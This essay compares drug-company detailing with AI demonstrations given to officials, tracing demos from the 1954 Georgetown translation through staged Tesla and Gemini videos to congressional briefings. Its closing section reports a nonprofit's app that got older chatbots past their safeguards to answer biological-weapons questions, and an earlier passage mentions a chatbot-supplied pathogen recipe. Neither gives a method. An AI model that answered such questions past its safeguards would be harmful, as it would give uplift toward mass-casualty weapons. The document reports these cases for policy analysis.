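Drug companies argue that detailing spreads news of useful treatments, and sometimes it probably does, since busy doctors can't read every trial. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that organizations and regions that restricted detailing or gifts took up new medicines later and less often. Slower uptake can lead to deaths if a medicine is a real advance, but it may save lives if the medicine turns out to have dangerous side effects.

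The strongest evidence in favour of promotion comes from *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025), a study of one important class of heart drugs. Conflict-of-interest rules at teaching hospitals indirectly affected payments to other doctors, to varying degrees. Grennan and colleagues used this variation, which had little to do with doctors' own preferences, to estimate the effect of payments. The payments increased prescribing, and companies aimed them at the doctors who responded most.

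They then asked whether the extra prescriptions were a good thing. In their economic model, high drug prices lead doctors to prescribe too little, and payments raise prescribing towards the right level, though at great financial cost. Patients and insurers benefit overall only if doctors would otherwise have prescribed far too little for other reasons as well, such as habit. Clinical data suggested that they would have, so the estimated net effect on consumers was positive.

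That conclusion depends on the model and covers one class of drugs, and the cancer results suggest the opposite. But the same reasoning applies to AI showcases. If officials greatly underestimate what AI can do, or how dangerous it is, a one-sided demonstration may make their beliefs more accurate. If their beliefs were already about right, the same demonstration will make them less accurate. Judging the effect requires knowing the truth about AI risk as well as how much beliefs changed, and that truth is much harder to establish than the right rate of prescribing for a heart drug.

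### Academic detailing

In the early 1980s, researchers began to ask whether drug representatives' methods would work for people with no product to sell. In academic detailing, a pharmacist, doctor or other trained visitor from a university or nonprofit visits doctors in person to present the evidence on a treatment.

In *Principles of Educational Outreach*, Soumerai and Avorn (1990) explain how they adapted drug-company sales techniques, drawing partly on interviews with former representatives. The visitor first finds out why the doctor prescribes as they do. If a doctor knowingly prescribes a weak painkiller because patients ask for it, more data on its strength would be useless, but a leaflet that helps the doctor refuse might work better. The visitor also keeps to a few messages, repeats them, and returns for a second visit.

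Representatives had learned to mention their own drug's disadvantages, because an audience that knows about a drawback will distrust a speaker who ignores it. Soumerai and Avorn point out that competitors have usually told the doctor about the drawback already. So a presenter who volunteers a weakness is not necessarily neutral. An AI developer that tells officials its chatbot sometimes makes things up is in a similar position, because the officials have almost certainly heard that already.

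*Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* describes an early randomized trial with 435 doctors, in which visits by pharmacists changed what doctors prescribed, and more visits produced more change. Soumerai and Avorn report that two short visits reduced inappropriate prescribing of three kinds of drug by 14% compared with a control group. Two of the three were the blood-vessel drugs and propoxyphene, about which advertising had misled many doctors. Of the doctors offered a visit, 92% accepted, which Soumerai and Avorn attribute partly to the visitors' link with a medical school. They estimate that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it cost.

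Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, reviewed 118 studies from 2007 to 2022. In 25 of the 36 most reliable studies, at least one prescribing habit improved significantly. The median change was 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction, compared with 5.6 points in an earlier review of randomized trials. But 26 of the 36 studies combined the visits with other measures, such as feedback on the doctor's own prescribing or computer reminders, so the improvement can't be attributed to the visits alone. Some of the reviewers work for Alosa Health, a nonprofit that provides academic detailing, and one of them, Jerry Avorn, helped invent the practice.

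A few trials found much larger effects. In Nepal, four monthly sessions of under half an hour, with no other intervention, raised by 48.5 percentage points the share of children with diarrhoea whose treatment followed the guidelines. Short visits can apparently improve treatment a lot where practice is poor and the better treatment is simple.

Short, persuasive, face-to-face sessions can therefore carry sound information, and the format alone is no reason to dismiss an AI briefing. But such sessions don't always work. Spurling and colleagues describe two randomized trials in which company representatives delivered messages that a health authority or a university had helped to design. One promoted a cheaper stomach drug in Britain, and the other encouraged sensible use of antibiotics for ear infections in Canada. Neither changed prescribing significantly. The British trial had only 79 doctors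 and might have missed a modest effect, but the Canadian one had more than 1,200. Doctors may have discounted the messages because they came from company representatives, much as legislators seemed to respond to a caucus staffer but not to a lobbyist with the same facts.

### How far the comparison holds

Doctors make the same kind of decision repeatedly, while a legislator may vote on a major AI bill only once. A small, temporary effect is therefore worth more to a company when it influences doctors. A 4% rise in spending on a cancer drug is valuable to its maker because thousands of doctors prescribe it every month, and the company can send someone back when the effect fades. Carey and colleagues found that in 29% of the cases where a doctor had received any payment for a drug, the doctor received six or more payments over five years.

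Suppose a demonstration similarly raised an undecided legislator's chance of supporting a bill by 4%, from 50% to 52%. On average, it would gain one extra vote for every fifty undecided members who saw it, which would rarely change the result. But a law can last for decades, while a doctor can switch drugs next month, so a showcase that tips a close vote matters much more than any single lunch. A company that knows when the vote will be also doesn't need the effect to last ten months.

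Prescribing repeatedly also gives doctors some chance to notice their mistakes. If a new antibiotic fails on several patients, the doctor will see it. But a doctor can't tell from a handful of cases whether a drug extends life by a few months. Policymakers get even less feedback on a law meant to prevent a rare disaster, because in most years no disaster will happen whether or not the law works.

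Companies and researchers can also count prescriptions easily. Morreim describes drug companies buying pharmacy records to learn what each doctor prescribes and what tends to influence them. An AI company can see whether a legislator sponsors a bill it favours, but such events are few, and each has many possible causes besides the company's showcases. Its showcases may therefore be less finely tuned than visits to doctors, which drug companies have practised for more than a century. The lack of data also means that a large effect on officials could go undetected for years.

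The gifts also differ. Nearly all the payments in the cancer study were meals, and the study can't separate the effect of the food from that of the conversation. Most of the meals were so inexpensive that gratitude for the food seems an unlikely explanation, and they may mainly secure the doctor's time. Congressional gift rules limit what AI companies can offer, but may therefore not weaken the effect on officials much. A company can also get an official's time by offering, for example, an hour with a model that hardly anyone else has seen. The session gives the official useful information but is also a favour, and the official may hesitate to criticise the company if doing so could mean losing the next invitation.

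*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that the federal law requiring drug companies to disclose payments to doctors reduced their spending on doctors' meals and the number of doctors they reached that way. Its main analysis found no significant effect on travel payments. Disclosure rules for gifts would capture even less of what matters in AI, because the valuable thing there is access.

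The largest difference is that a regulator has already reviewed the drug. A company must submit its trials and win approval before it can sell a drug in the United States, so its representatives choose facts from a record that someone else has examined. This limits how misleading a visit can be, and it allowed Ziegler and colleagues to check each statement against a reference book. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, and no comparable book exists. Officials who saw Mythos demonstrated in May 2026 had little to compare it with besides the developer's own account.

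An example selected by a company can probably mislead officials about AI more than doctors about drugs, because officials have less other evidence to weigh against it. Officials' one advantage is that their staff can try a released model themselves, whereas a doctor cannot run a private trial of a cancer drug.

The comparison with medicine is least useful for demonstrations of danger. Drug representatives almost always want doctors to think better of a product, so there is little research on sellers who raise an alarm. In the closest case, an American regulator required the main manufacturer of propoxyphene to warn doctors about the drug's risks, by letter and through its representatives. Spurling and colleagues report that use kept falling at about 8% a year, as it had before the warning, and that overdose rates did not change. But the company was required to give this warning, which could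 only hurt its sales. An AI developer that shows officials a dangerous model has usually chosen to do so, may gain from their alarm, and is using a much more memorable format than a letter.

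## AI demonstrations from 1954 to 2026 and how well they predicted

AI demonstrations can be compared with later events as far back as January 1954, when a computer translated Russian sentences into readable English in front of reporters. The translations were genuine, but the accompanying forecasts were wrong by decades.

### Experiments and displays

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome is in doubt, from a display, which the presenter has rehearsed until it works. One of his examples is a crash from July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) drove a train at 100 miles an hour into one of the flasks it used to carry spent nuclear fuel by rail. The crash wrecked the train, but the flask lost only 0.26 pounds of pressure out of 100, according to Discover. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the CEGB's chairman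 telling the cameras that people who doubted this were "not going to be convinced by anything".

Engineers learned little from the crash that they couldn't have learned from ordinary tests, as IFLScience points out. The CEGB staged it to reassure the public and spent about £4 million on the crash and related stunts. A locomotive crumples on impact and absorbs much of the energy, so its destruction makes the flask look stronger than the crash alone can prove. A rigid obstacle or a long fire might have been a harder test.

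Viewers learned mainly that the CEGB was confident, because an organization that expected the flask to burst would not have invited television crews. That confidence was based on earlier tests that few viewers had seen.

Collins and Pinch discuss the train alongside an aircraft. In December 1984, two American government agencies crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in the California desert, hoping to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. They had called the crash a demonstration, but it turned out to be an experiment, producing a large fireball and a fire that burned for more than an hour.

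Most technology demos are displays. In *Demo or Die* (Wagner and Capucciati, 1996), two designers at the software company SunSoft describe a demo they built as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product". It ran on the company's real technology, but the designers gave it its own story and visual style. In demos like this, the presenter plays an ordinary user in an imagined workplace, and the audience sees how the product would fit into that workplace if everything went well.

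Claude Rosental, another sociologist who studies public demonstrations, notes that people use them for more than proof and persuasion, such as managing projects and making deals. A rehearsed demo can serve those purposes well, but it becomes a problem when the audience treats it as a test.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

The 1954 demonstration took place at IBM's headquarters in New York. Hutchins reconstructs it in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* from press reports and the developers' later papers. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had gone to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic and left convinced. He decided that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory, and took the idea to IBM's founder, an old friend.

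The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin wrote the language rules, and an IBM programmer turned them into code. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents. Number codes in the dictionary determined when the computer checked a neighbouring item, which equivalent it chose and whether it swapped the order of two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". If the ending was *-a*, its code made the computer print "angle".

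This worked well for some of the chemistry sentences, which made up most of the demonstration. Many followed a pattern such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", so the team could have covered similar sentences by adding words to the dictionary. But Garvin had written codes specifically to make the sentences on general subjects translate correctly.

For example, the Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the computer selected a translation based on the code on the word before it. The name Vladimir had the code for "appears", as in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", while the words for "law" and "understanding" had the code for "constitutes". With those codes, the system would have mistranslated the Russian for "Vladimir is the director", which uses the same verb. Hutchins calls it "a bit of trickery" that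 the system correctly translated a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds by checking the word "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science".

The team also avoided most of what makes Russian hard to translate. The sentences contained no negatives or questions, and each had only one clause. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a translator must decide where English needs them, but the team chose sentences that needed very few. Before any programming began, people who knew no Russian had tested the rules by hand with cards. IBM described them as "government officials and others in Washington". The New York event was a display in Collins's terms.

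Reporters then chose which sentences to print. IBM said that the computer had translated more than sixty, but Hutchins found only twelve in all the contemporary reports. Seven of the twelve were on general subjects, probably because newspaper readers would find them more interesting than statements about crude oil. The public therefore saw a disproportionate number of the sentences that gave the least evidence of what the system could do with new text.

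### What the presenters disclosed and what they forecast

The organizers were open about the system's size. Nearly every report gave its vocabulary of 250 words and its six rules. Dostert called the event a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. The coverage did not make clear that the team had built the dictionary around the sentences used in the demonstration. A reader who knew only the system's size might assume that it could translate anything within its vocabulary, and that a larger vocabulary would be enough to translate a book.

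Plumb (1954) wrote in the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Dostert forecast that translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's head of applied science expected to have a special translating machine in three to five years.

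Dostert's estimate assumed that a vocabulary 80 times as large would need only about 17 times as many rules. His later progress report, *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957), mentions a program of some 500 statements that dealt only with Russian noun and verb endings. Program statements aren't strictly comparable to the original rules, but the difficulty was clearly growing much faster than he had expected. The Georgetown team examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then, according to Hutchins, decided not to continue with it.

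IBM said in its press release that translating even this small sample took two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. This was a clue to how difficult translation was, but few reporters repeated the comparison.

The demonstration proved that a computer could produce correct English from some Russian sentences. The forecasts depended on how well the method would work on text that nobody had prepared for it, and the demonstration provided no evidence of that. The forecasts were mostly the presenters' opinions, although seeing the machine work probably made them easier to believe.

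### How much money followed

Hutchins writes that the "immediate result" was funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and that attracting funds was probably one of Dostert's more important aims. Government records suggest that the funding came more slowly and less directly.

In *Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a statement prepared for a House committee, a senior CIA official dates the agency's interest to 1951. CIA representatives attended the same 1952 conference as Dostert. Over the next two years or so, the agency considered proposals from several institutions, including Georgetown. In early 1955 it sounded out the Department of Defense about one of Dostert's proposals. Defense officials declined to pay, but said they would be very interested in such a device "once its feasibility has been firmly established". The demonstration a year earlier had evidently not settled the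 question of feasibility for them.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a committee's review of the field for the government, dates Georgetown's first grant to 29 June 1956, almost thirty months after the demonstration. The CIA supplied $65,000 and the National Science Foundation $35,000. Dostert describes the work between the demonstration and the grant as "very limited".

Dostert instead attributes the revival of American support to a Soviet institute's announcement in 1956 that its computer had translated English into Russian. The institute acknowledged a connection with the Georgetown work, and the head of the Soviet effort had visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently watched a demonstration there. The New York event may therefore have helped win American funding indirectly, by encouraging Soviet work that then worried American officials. But the CIA was already looking for a way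 to fund Georgetown in 1955, so the Soviet announcement can't be the whole explanation either.

Personal connections may also have mattered. Dostert was a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (Physics Today, 2017) describes Dostert as gifted at securing federal grants. Borel's statement of the agency's reasons for supporting the research does not mention the 1954 demonstration.

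By ALPAC's figures, the federal government had spent about $19.8 million on machine translation research by 1965. Georgetown received about $1.7 million of it, or 9%. The Air Force alone spent $9.6 million, none of it listed as going to Georgetown. Hutchins credits the demonstration with stimulating research at several other institutions, and he may well be right, but some of them were working on the subject before 1954. The whole $19.8 million can't be attributed to the demonstration, and even for Georgetown's share, the records don't show what would have happened without it.

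The demonstration had a lasting effect on how officials described the field. Six years later, a report by the US House of Representatives (1960) described it as the first success in translating Russian into English by machine, in almost the same words that Dostert, its presenter, had used in 1957.

### The 1966 verdict

In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations and had to employ people to correct them. ALPAC found that the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. Seven years after Dostert's deadline, the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

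ALPAC also reported tests in which readers worked 21% more slowly with uncorrected machine translations of physics papers than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed samples of recent output from four systems. One system, essentially Georgetown's, left many Russian words untranslated and gave "maritime piglets" for "guinea pigs".

The committee set these samples beside eleven sentences that it attributed to the 1954 experiment, which had raised hopes for the field. The eleven sentences read much better, and ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee used an artificial display to judge systems that had to handle real articles. His objection is partly fair. The committee did say that the early text was simple or selected, and it noted elsewhere that excellent results on such text had little significance.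 But a reader who compared the samples in 1966 would naturally conclude that the field had gone backwards, when it had taken on a much harder task.

ALPAC based its conclusions partly on quality, but also on its findings that the supply of human translators exceeded demand and that English was already the main language of science. Sponsors had also been losing confidence for four or five years before the report, according to Nelson (1967), a news article in *Science*. ALPAC's spending figures only partly support this. The Air Force's budget for the research fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964.

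Some users were more satisfied with machine translation than the committee was. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used uncorrected machine translations because they arrived quickly. Georgetown's new project director admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the technology, but still predicted freely usable machine translation within "4 to 5 years, and perhaps earlier". The field collapsed soon after the report, and Physics Today says interest took two decades to revive.

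### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters a program called the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It ran on an IBM computer and, after about fifty attempts, learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the technology to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

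As in 1954, the result was real and modest, and the audience heard how many attempts the machine needed to learn the task. But sorting cards into two groups was no evidence that such machines would walk or become conscious. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple perceptrons cannot perform certain basic tasks, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks. Yet today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many more layers, and some can talk, write and interpret images. An official who believed the Navy would have been badly wrong for half a century, but dismissing neural networks for good in 1969 would also have proved a mistake.

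### When staging came to light

Hutchins knows of only one clear deception in the early years of machine translation. At a conference in Teddington, England, in 1961, Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the Georgetown project to start a company, presented excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. When audience members asked to try other Russian texts, the demonstrators refused, which exposed the deception. Asking to try other inputs is still one of the best checks on a demo.

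More recent demonstrations took between a few hours and several years to discredit. In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving through Californian streets and parking itself. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself.

Ashok Elluswamy, a senior engineer on Tesla's driver-assistance software, described what the video left out when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The car had followed a route that the team had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, a technique that customers' cars did not use. Test drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film it parking. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, rather than what customers could use at the time. Reuters reported his testimony in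 January 2023, more than six years after the video appeared.

Relevant test data had been public for most of that time. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report how often the system hands control back or a driver takes over. Tesla reported 182 such events in about 550 miles of testing in 2016, or roughly one every three miles. That figure may not describe the runs behind the video, but a viewer could have inferred from it that an uninterrupted drive was probably far from typical.

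On 6 December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. It commented on a drawing of a duck as the person drew it, followed a ball hidden under cups and recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors. Within about a day, it became public that Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, they had shown it pictures of all three gestures and added the hint that it was a game.

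In a note with the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the model's response times and shortened its answers, but it did not mention the still images or the typing. A separate blog post for developers showed the actual prompts. Anyone who compared the post with the video could have found how the two differed, but most viewers saw only the video. When Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google about the video, a spokesperson confirmed how the company had made it.

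In February 2026, a university presented a Chinese robot dog as its own in New Delhi. Exposing this took even less investigation, since internet users recognised the robot. The deception was about who had built the robot, not what it could do, but a robot's origin matters just as much to a minister who wants to know how advanced the country's own industry is.

Each of these cases came to light because someone had access to evidence that the presenter did not control or had not expected people to examine. Without the lawsuit, Tesla's practice runs might still be unknown. Since 2023, officials have attended closed briefings on unreleased models, which give outsiders fewer chances to find such evidence.

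### Demonstrations that declared their selection

Some presenters have disclosed how many attempts their examples took, which a careful audience needs to know to judge how typical the results are. In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The best-known example was a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled it as machine-written with "10 tries", meaning it was picked from ten attempts. Another sample, an angry essay against recycling, had taken 25.

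The labels showed how many attempts each sample was chosen from. OpenAI also said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. It admitted it had chosen which labelled samples to show, which was a kind of cherry-picking, and it released a large set of unselected output that readers could compare with the best examples.

GPT-2 was a good predictor of later language models. Larger models built on the same principle soon wrote fluent text far more reliably, and one of them powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's accompanying warning was less accurate, at least at first. The company held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam, but when it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Samples of the model's writing couldn't show how many people would want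 to misuse it, or whether machine-written propaganda would work better than human-written propaganda.

### Tests with the rules fixed in advance

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set the task itself instead of leaving the choice to developers. It offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest. DARPA chose the route, kept it secret until shortly before the start and allowed no human help on the way.

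| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 |
| Best result | about 7 miles | finished in under 7 hours |

The audience at DARPA's races for driverless vehicles saw every failure as well as every success, so it could tell how often the vehicles failed. But even a fair test can predict poorly. Someone who judged the technology by the 2004 race would have thought it hopeless, yet all but one of the finalists in 2005 went further than the previous year's best. The 2005 race could have misled people in the opposite direction, because it took place in a desert without ordinary traffic. Another 15 years passed before Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

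Officials had expected faster progress. In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015, and the military did not come close. A test can measure current ability accurately, but a forecast also depends on how quickly that ability improves and how much harder the real task is. Unlike a single demonstration, two races a year apart gave some idea of how quickly the vehicles were improving.

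In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind matched its Go-playing program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind helped organize the match, so it wasn't an independent test. But the rules of Go were ancient, the two sides had agreed to play all five games regardless of the score, and millions of people watched live. Lee had predicted he would lose at most one game, but AlphaGo won four. It lost the fourth game after an unexpected move by Lee. By Collins's definition, the match was an experiment, because neither side could be sure of the outcome.

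The match was excellent evidence about Go. Later programs were so strong that no human could expect to win a normal game against them. But strong play against strong opponents did not rule out hidden weaknesses. In 2023, an American amateur beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for flaws. The match also provided little evidence about tasks without fixed rules and a clear winner.

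AlphaGo may have affected government policy more than any other AI demonstration of its time. In July 2017, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victory had been a kind of "Sputnik moment" for China.

The professors were well placed to know, but they gave their account after the event, and the comparison makes a good story. China had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so officials must have been working on the subject before Lee lost. The American government also published an AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Beijing another reason to act. The match probably added urgency to work already under way, much as the 1954 translation demonstration seems to have done in Moscow. In both cases, a public success in one country may have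 influenced a rival government at least as much as its own government.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

These cases can't show how often demonstrations mislead, because they are a selected sample. People remember demonstrations that were triumphs or scandals and forget the many that showed an ordinary product doing roughly what it later did for customers. Staged demonstrations that nobody exposed are also either missing from the list or included as successes.

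A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that companies give 1,000 demonstrations, of which 100 are seriously misleading. Journalists expose 20 of those, and the public remembers these 20 but only 10 of the 900 honest ones. Two-thirds of the remembered demonstrations are then misleading, although the true figure is 10%. If journalists exposed fewer and nostalgia preserved more of the honest ones, the remembered share could easily be too low. Measuring the real failure rate would require listing demonstrations as they happen, recording what each presenter forecast, and checking all the forecasts some years later.

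The cases are more useful for showing which mistakes are possible, including too much scepticism. Machine translation, which ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of, is now free and instant on a phone. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. About a year after Google's edited video, users of a rival's chatbot could talk with it about whatever their phone's camera was showing. A viewer who learned in December 2023 that Google had staged the conversation was right to conclude that Gemini couldn't yet do what the video showed, but would have been wrong to conclude that the ability was far away. The staging was evidence about one company's system at one time, and several companies were working on the same problem.

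## What officials have been shown since 2023

ChatGPT is easy to demonstrate because anyone can type a question and read the answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began showing it to members of Congress within weeks of its release in November 2022. By June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 of them, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). OpenAI had already sent its chief scientist to show lawmakers an image generator in 2021.

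Officials have since watched many other demonstrations, some meant to impress them and some to alarm them. Public accounts usually cover who presented and what officials told reporters right afterward. These accounts are good evidence that officials paid attention and said they were alarmed, but poor evidence of lasting changes in belief.

### A dinner at the Capitol

On 15 May 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner for about 60 House members. Altman spent two and a half hours showing them ChatGPT and answering questions. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu found the results convincing, and the audience chuckled.

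The requests were well chosen. Bills that name post offices are short and formulaic, and Congress has passed hundreds of them, so ChatGPT had plenty of examples to imitate. The members knew what such a bill should look like and could judge the result. But a bill that creates a new rule is much harder to write, and two requests can't show how often a chatbot makes things up.

A guest told CNN (2023) that the members were "riveted" and that most of them accepted the need to regulate AI. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes Silicon Valley, said Altman had helped most by "ramping down the hype", for example by calling AI a tool, not a "creature". Some members may therefore have left less worried about AI but in favour of regulating it.

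Altman was also open to rules, and told a Senate hearing the next day that the government could license the most powerful systems. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned in The New York Times that licensing could benefit established companies like OpenAI.

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened that hearing with his own demonstration, a fake recording of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He pointed out that the same tools could have faked his endorsement of Vladimir Putin. He later praised Altman for "having a conversation" instead of reciting talking points. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican there, thought it was too early to be "too laudatory" of the company.

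Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, said the friendly hearing reflected how effective intimate events like the dinner had been. But that dinner was for House members, and the hearing was in the Senate. Altman had dinner with more than a dozen senators that evening, after he testified. Earlier private meetings may have helped him, but the senators probably also had little to dispute because he was asking for regulation.

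That month, experts and congressional staff told Semafor that a law regulating AI could pass both chambers within six months to a year. More than three years later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that federal lawmakers were still at the "concepts of a plan" stage. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, the hearing was about staying ahead of China, and he stressed the importance of not slowing American AI down (Goldman, 2025). A different committee held that hearing, and control of the Senate and the White House had changed, so the new emphasis doesn't show that individual senators had changed their minds. It does suggest that other factors easily outweighed any support the 2023 meetings built for regulation.

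### What President Biden saw

President Biden first tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 with his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. He asked about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware. Quartz reports that the two then had the chatbot explain the case as if to a first grader and write a legal brief for a Supreme Court case. Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog in the Oval Office.

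This demonstration was hardly a company showcase. Prabhakar had no product to sell, although her office worked on AI policy, and Biden drew his first question from something in his own week instead of a rehearsed list.

Biden also saw fakes of himself. *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024) includes a recording in which he recalls watching one and asking, "when the hell did I say that?" His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images and hearing voice cloning, which can imitate someone from three seconds of speech.

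On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, write that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling AI-made content. This is perhaps the clearest reported link since 2023 between a demonstration to an official and a particular provision. The link is plausible because labels are an obvious response to fakes.

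The evidence for it is still weak, because it comes largely from aides who were promoting the order and had good reason to describe a president deeply engaged with the subject. Several AI companies had already promised the White House in July to develop ways of marking AI-made content, so the idea was in circulation before the order. A fake picture of a dog also has no obvious connection to the order's requirement that leading developers share their safety test results.

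Biden had many other sources of information. His science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups. Labour and civil rights organizations were pressing for rules on existing harms. Scientists also showed him benefits, such as better models of extreme weather.

Biden also watched a film about a rogue AI, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, at Camp David. Reed, who watched it with him, said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". A film can make a danger easier to imagine, but it is not evidence about real AI systems. Fortune (2023) reports that the executive order on AI took months to prepare and that Biden was already alarmed when he watched the film, though nobody had said when that was.

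In a shorter account, Business Insider (2024) wrote that Biden tried ChatGPT and then, a few months later, "signed sweeping legislation". Readers will probably assume that the first event caused the second, though the two sentences don't say so. Biden signed an executive order, not legislation, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Test tubes and deepfakes

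Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing on AI and biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

The box made the danger vivid, but it couldn't show how much the chatbot had contributed, because Casagrande had the training to notice a wrong step and to know what to buy. Officials needed to know how much further someone without that training could get with a chatbot than with a search engine and a library. Answering that takes an experiment comparing novices who use the chatbot with novices who don't.

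In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety legislation, hosted demonstrations by researchers from 14 universities in a House office building. According to its announcement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, staffers and one named member of Congress, Representative Bill Foster, tried tools that designed viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drones' locations.

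University researchers built the demonstrations, which probably made them more credible than if the campaign group had built its own. But the group organized the exhibition around risks, so it was not a representative sample of AI research. The group was open about its purpose and, based on good attendance, said it was confident that the event would help motivate Congress to pass a law. No such law followed. Foster is a physicist with a long-standing interest in technology, so he may have been one of the members with the least to learn.

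CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, bases its demonstrations on people its audience knows. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, it uses public tools and information from places such as LinkedIn to make phishing emails, fake news stories and deepfakes of those people. At a May 2025 session for legislative staff in Sacramento, it copied the voice and image of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who had agreed to take part. He called the copies "strikingly accurate" and the session "a wake-up call for policymakers".

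Michael Moore, the security chief at the Arizona secretary of state's office, gave CivAI's demonstration to election officials from the state's 15 counties. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said. A deepfake of an audience member is more vivid than one of a stranger. It can also be better evidence, because a presenter who can imitate anyone in the audience hasn't simply picked an easy target. Lowenthal's case is weaker evidence because CivAI knew beforehand whom it would copy, and there are many recordings of politicians.

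CivAI doesn't recommend particular laws, although two groups that campaign on technology and democracy sponsored the Sacramento event. The session is hard to credit with much legislation, because states were already passing laws on AI. Montana became the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes that same month, and California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before.

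### When two selected accounts conflict

By early 2026, CivAI had shown more alarming material in about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got older models from Google and Anthropic to answer questions about biological weapons that their safeguards should have blocked. CivAI's co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara said senior staff at one congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such answers.

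Hiregowdara was in the room, but he also wants people to think that his demonstrations work. If his account is right, the staff had received two selective pieces of information, each partly true. Companies had strengthened the safeguards on their newest models, while CivAI was using an older class of models. A failure on an older model doesn't show how well its successor's safeguards work, so the staff needed to ask both visitors which models they meant.

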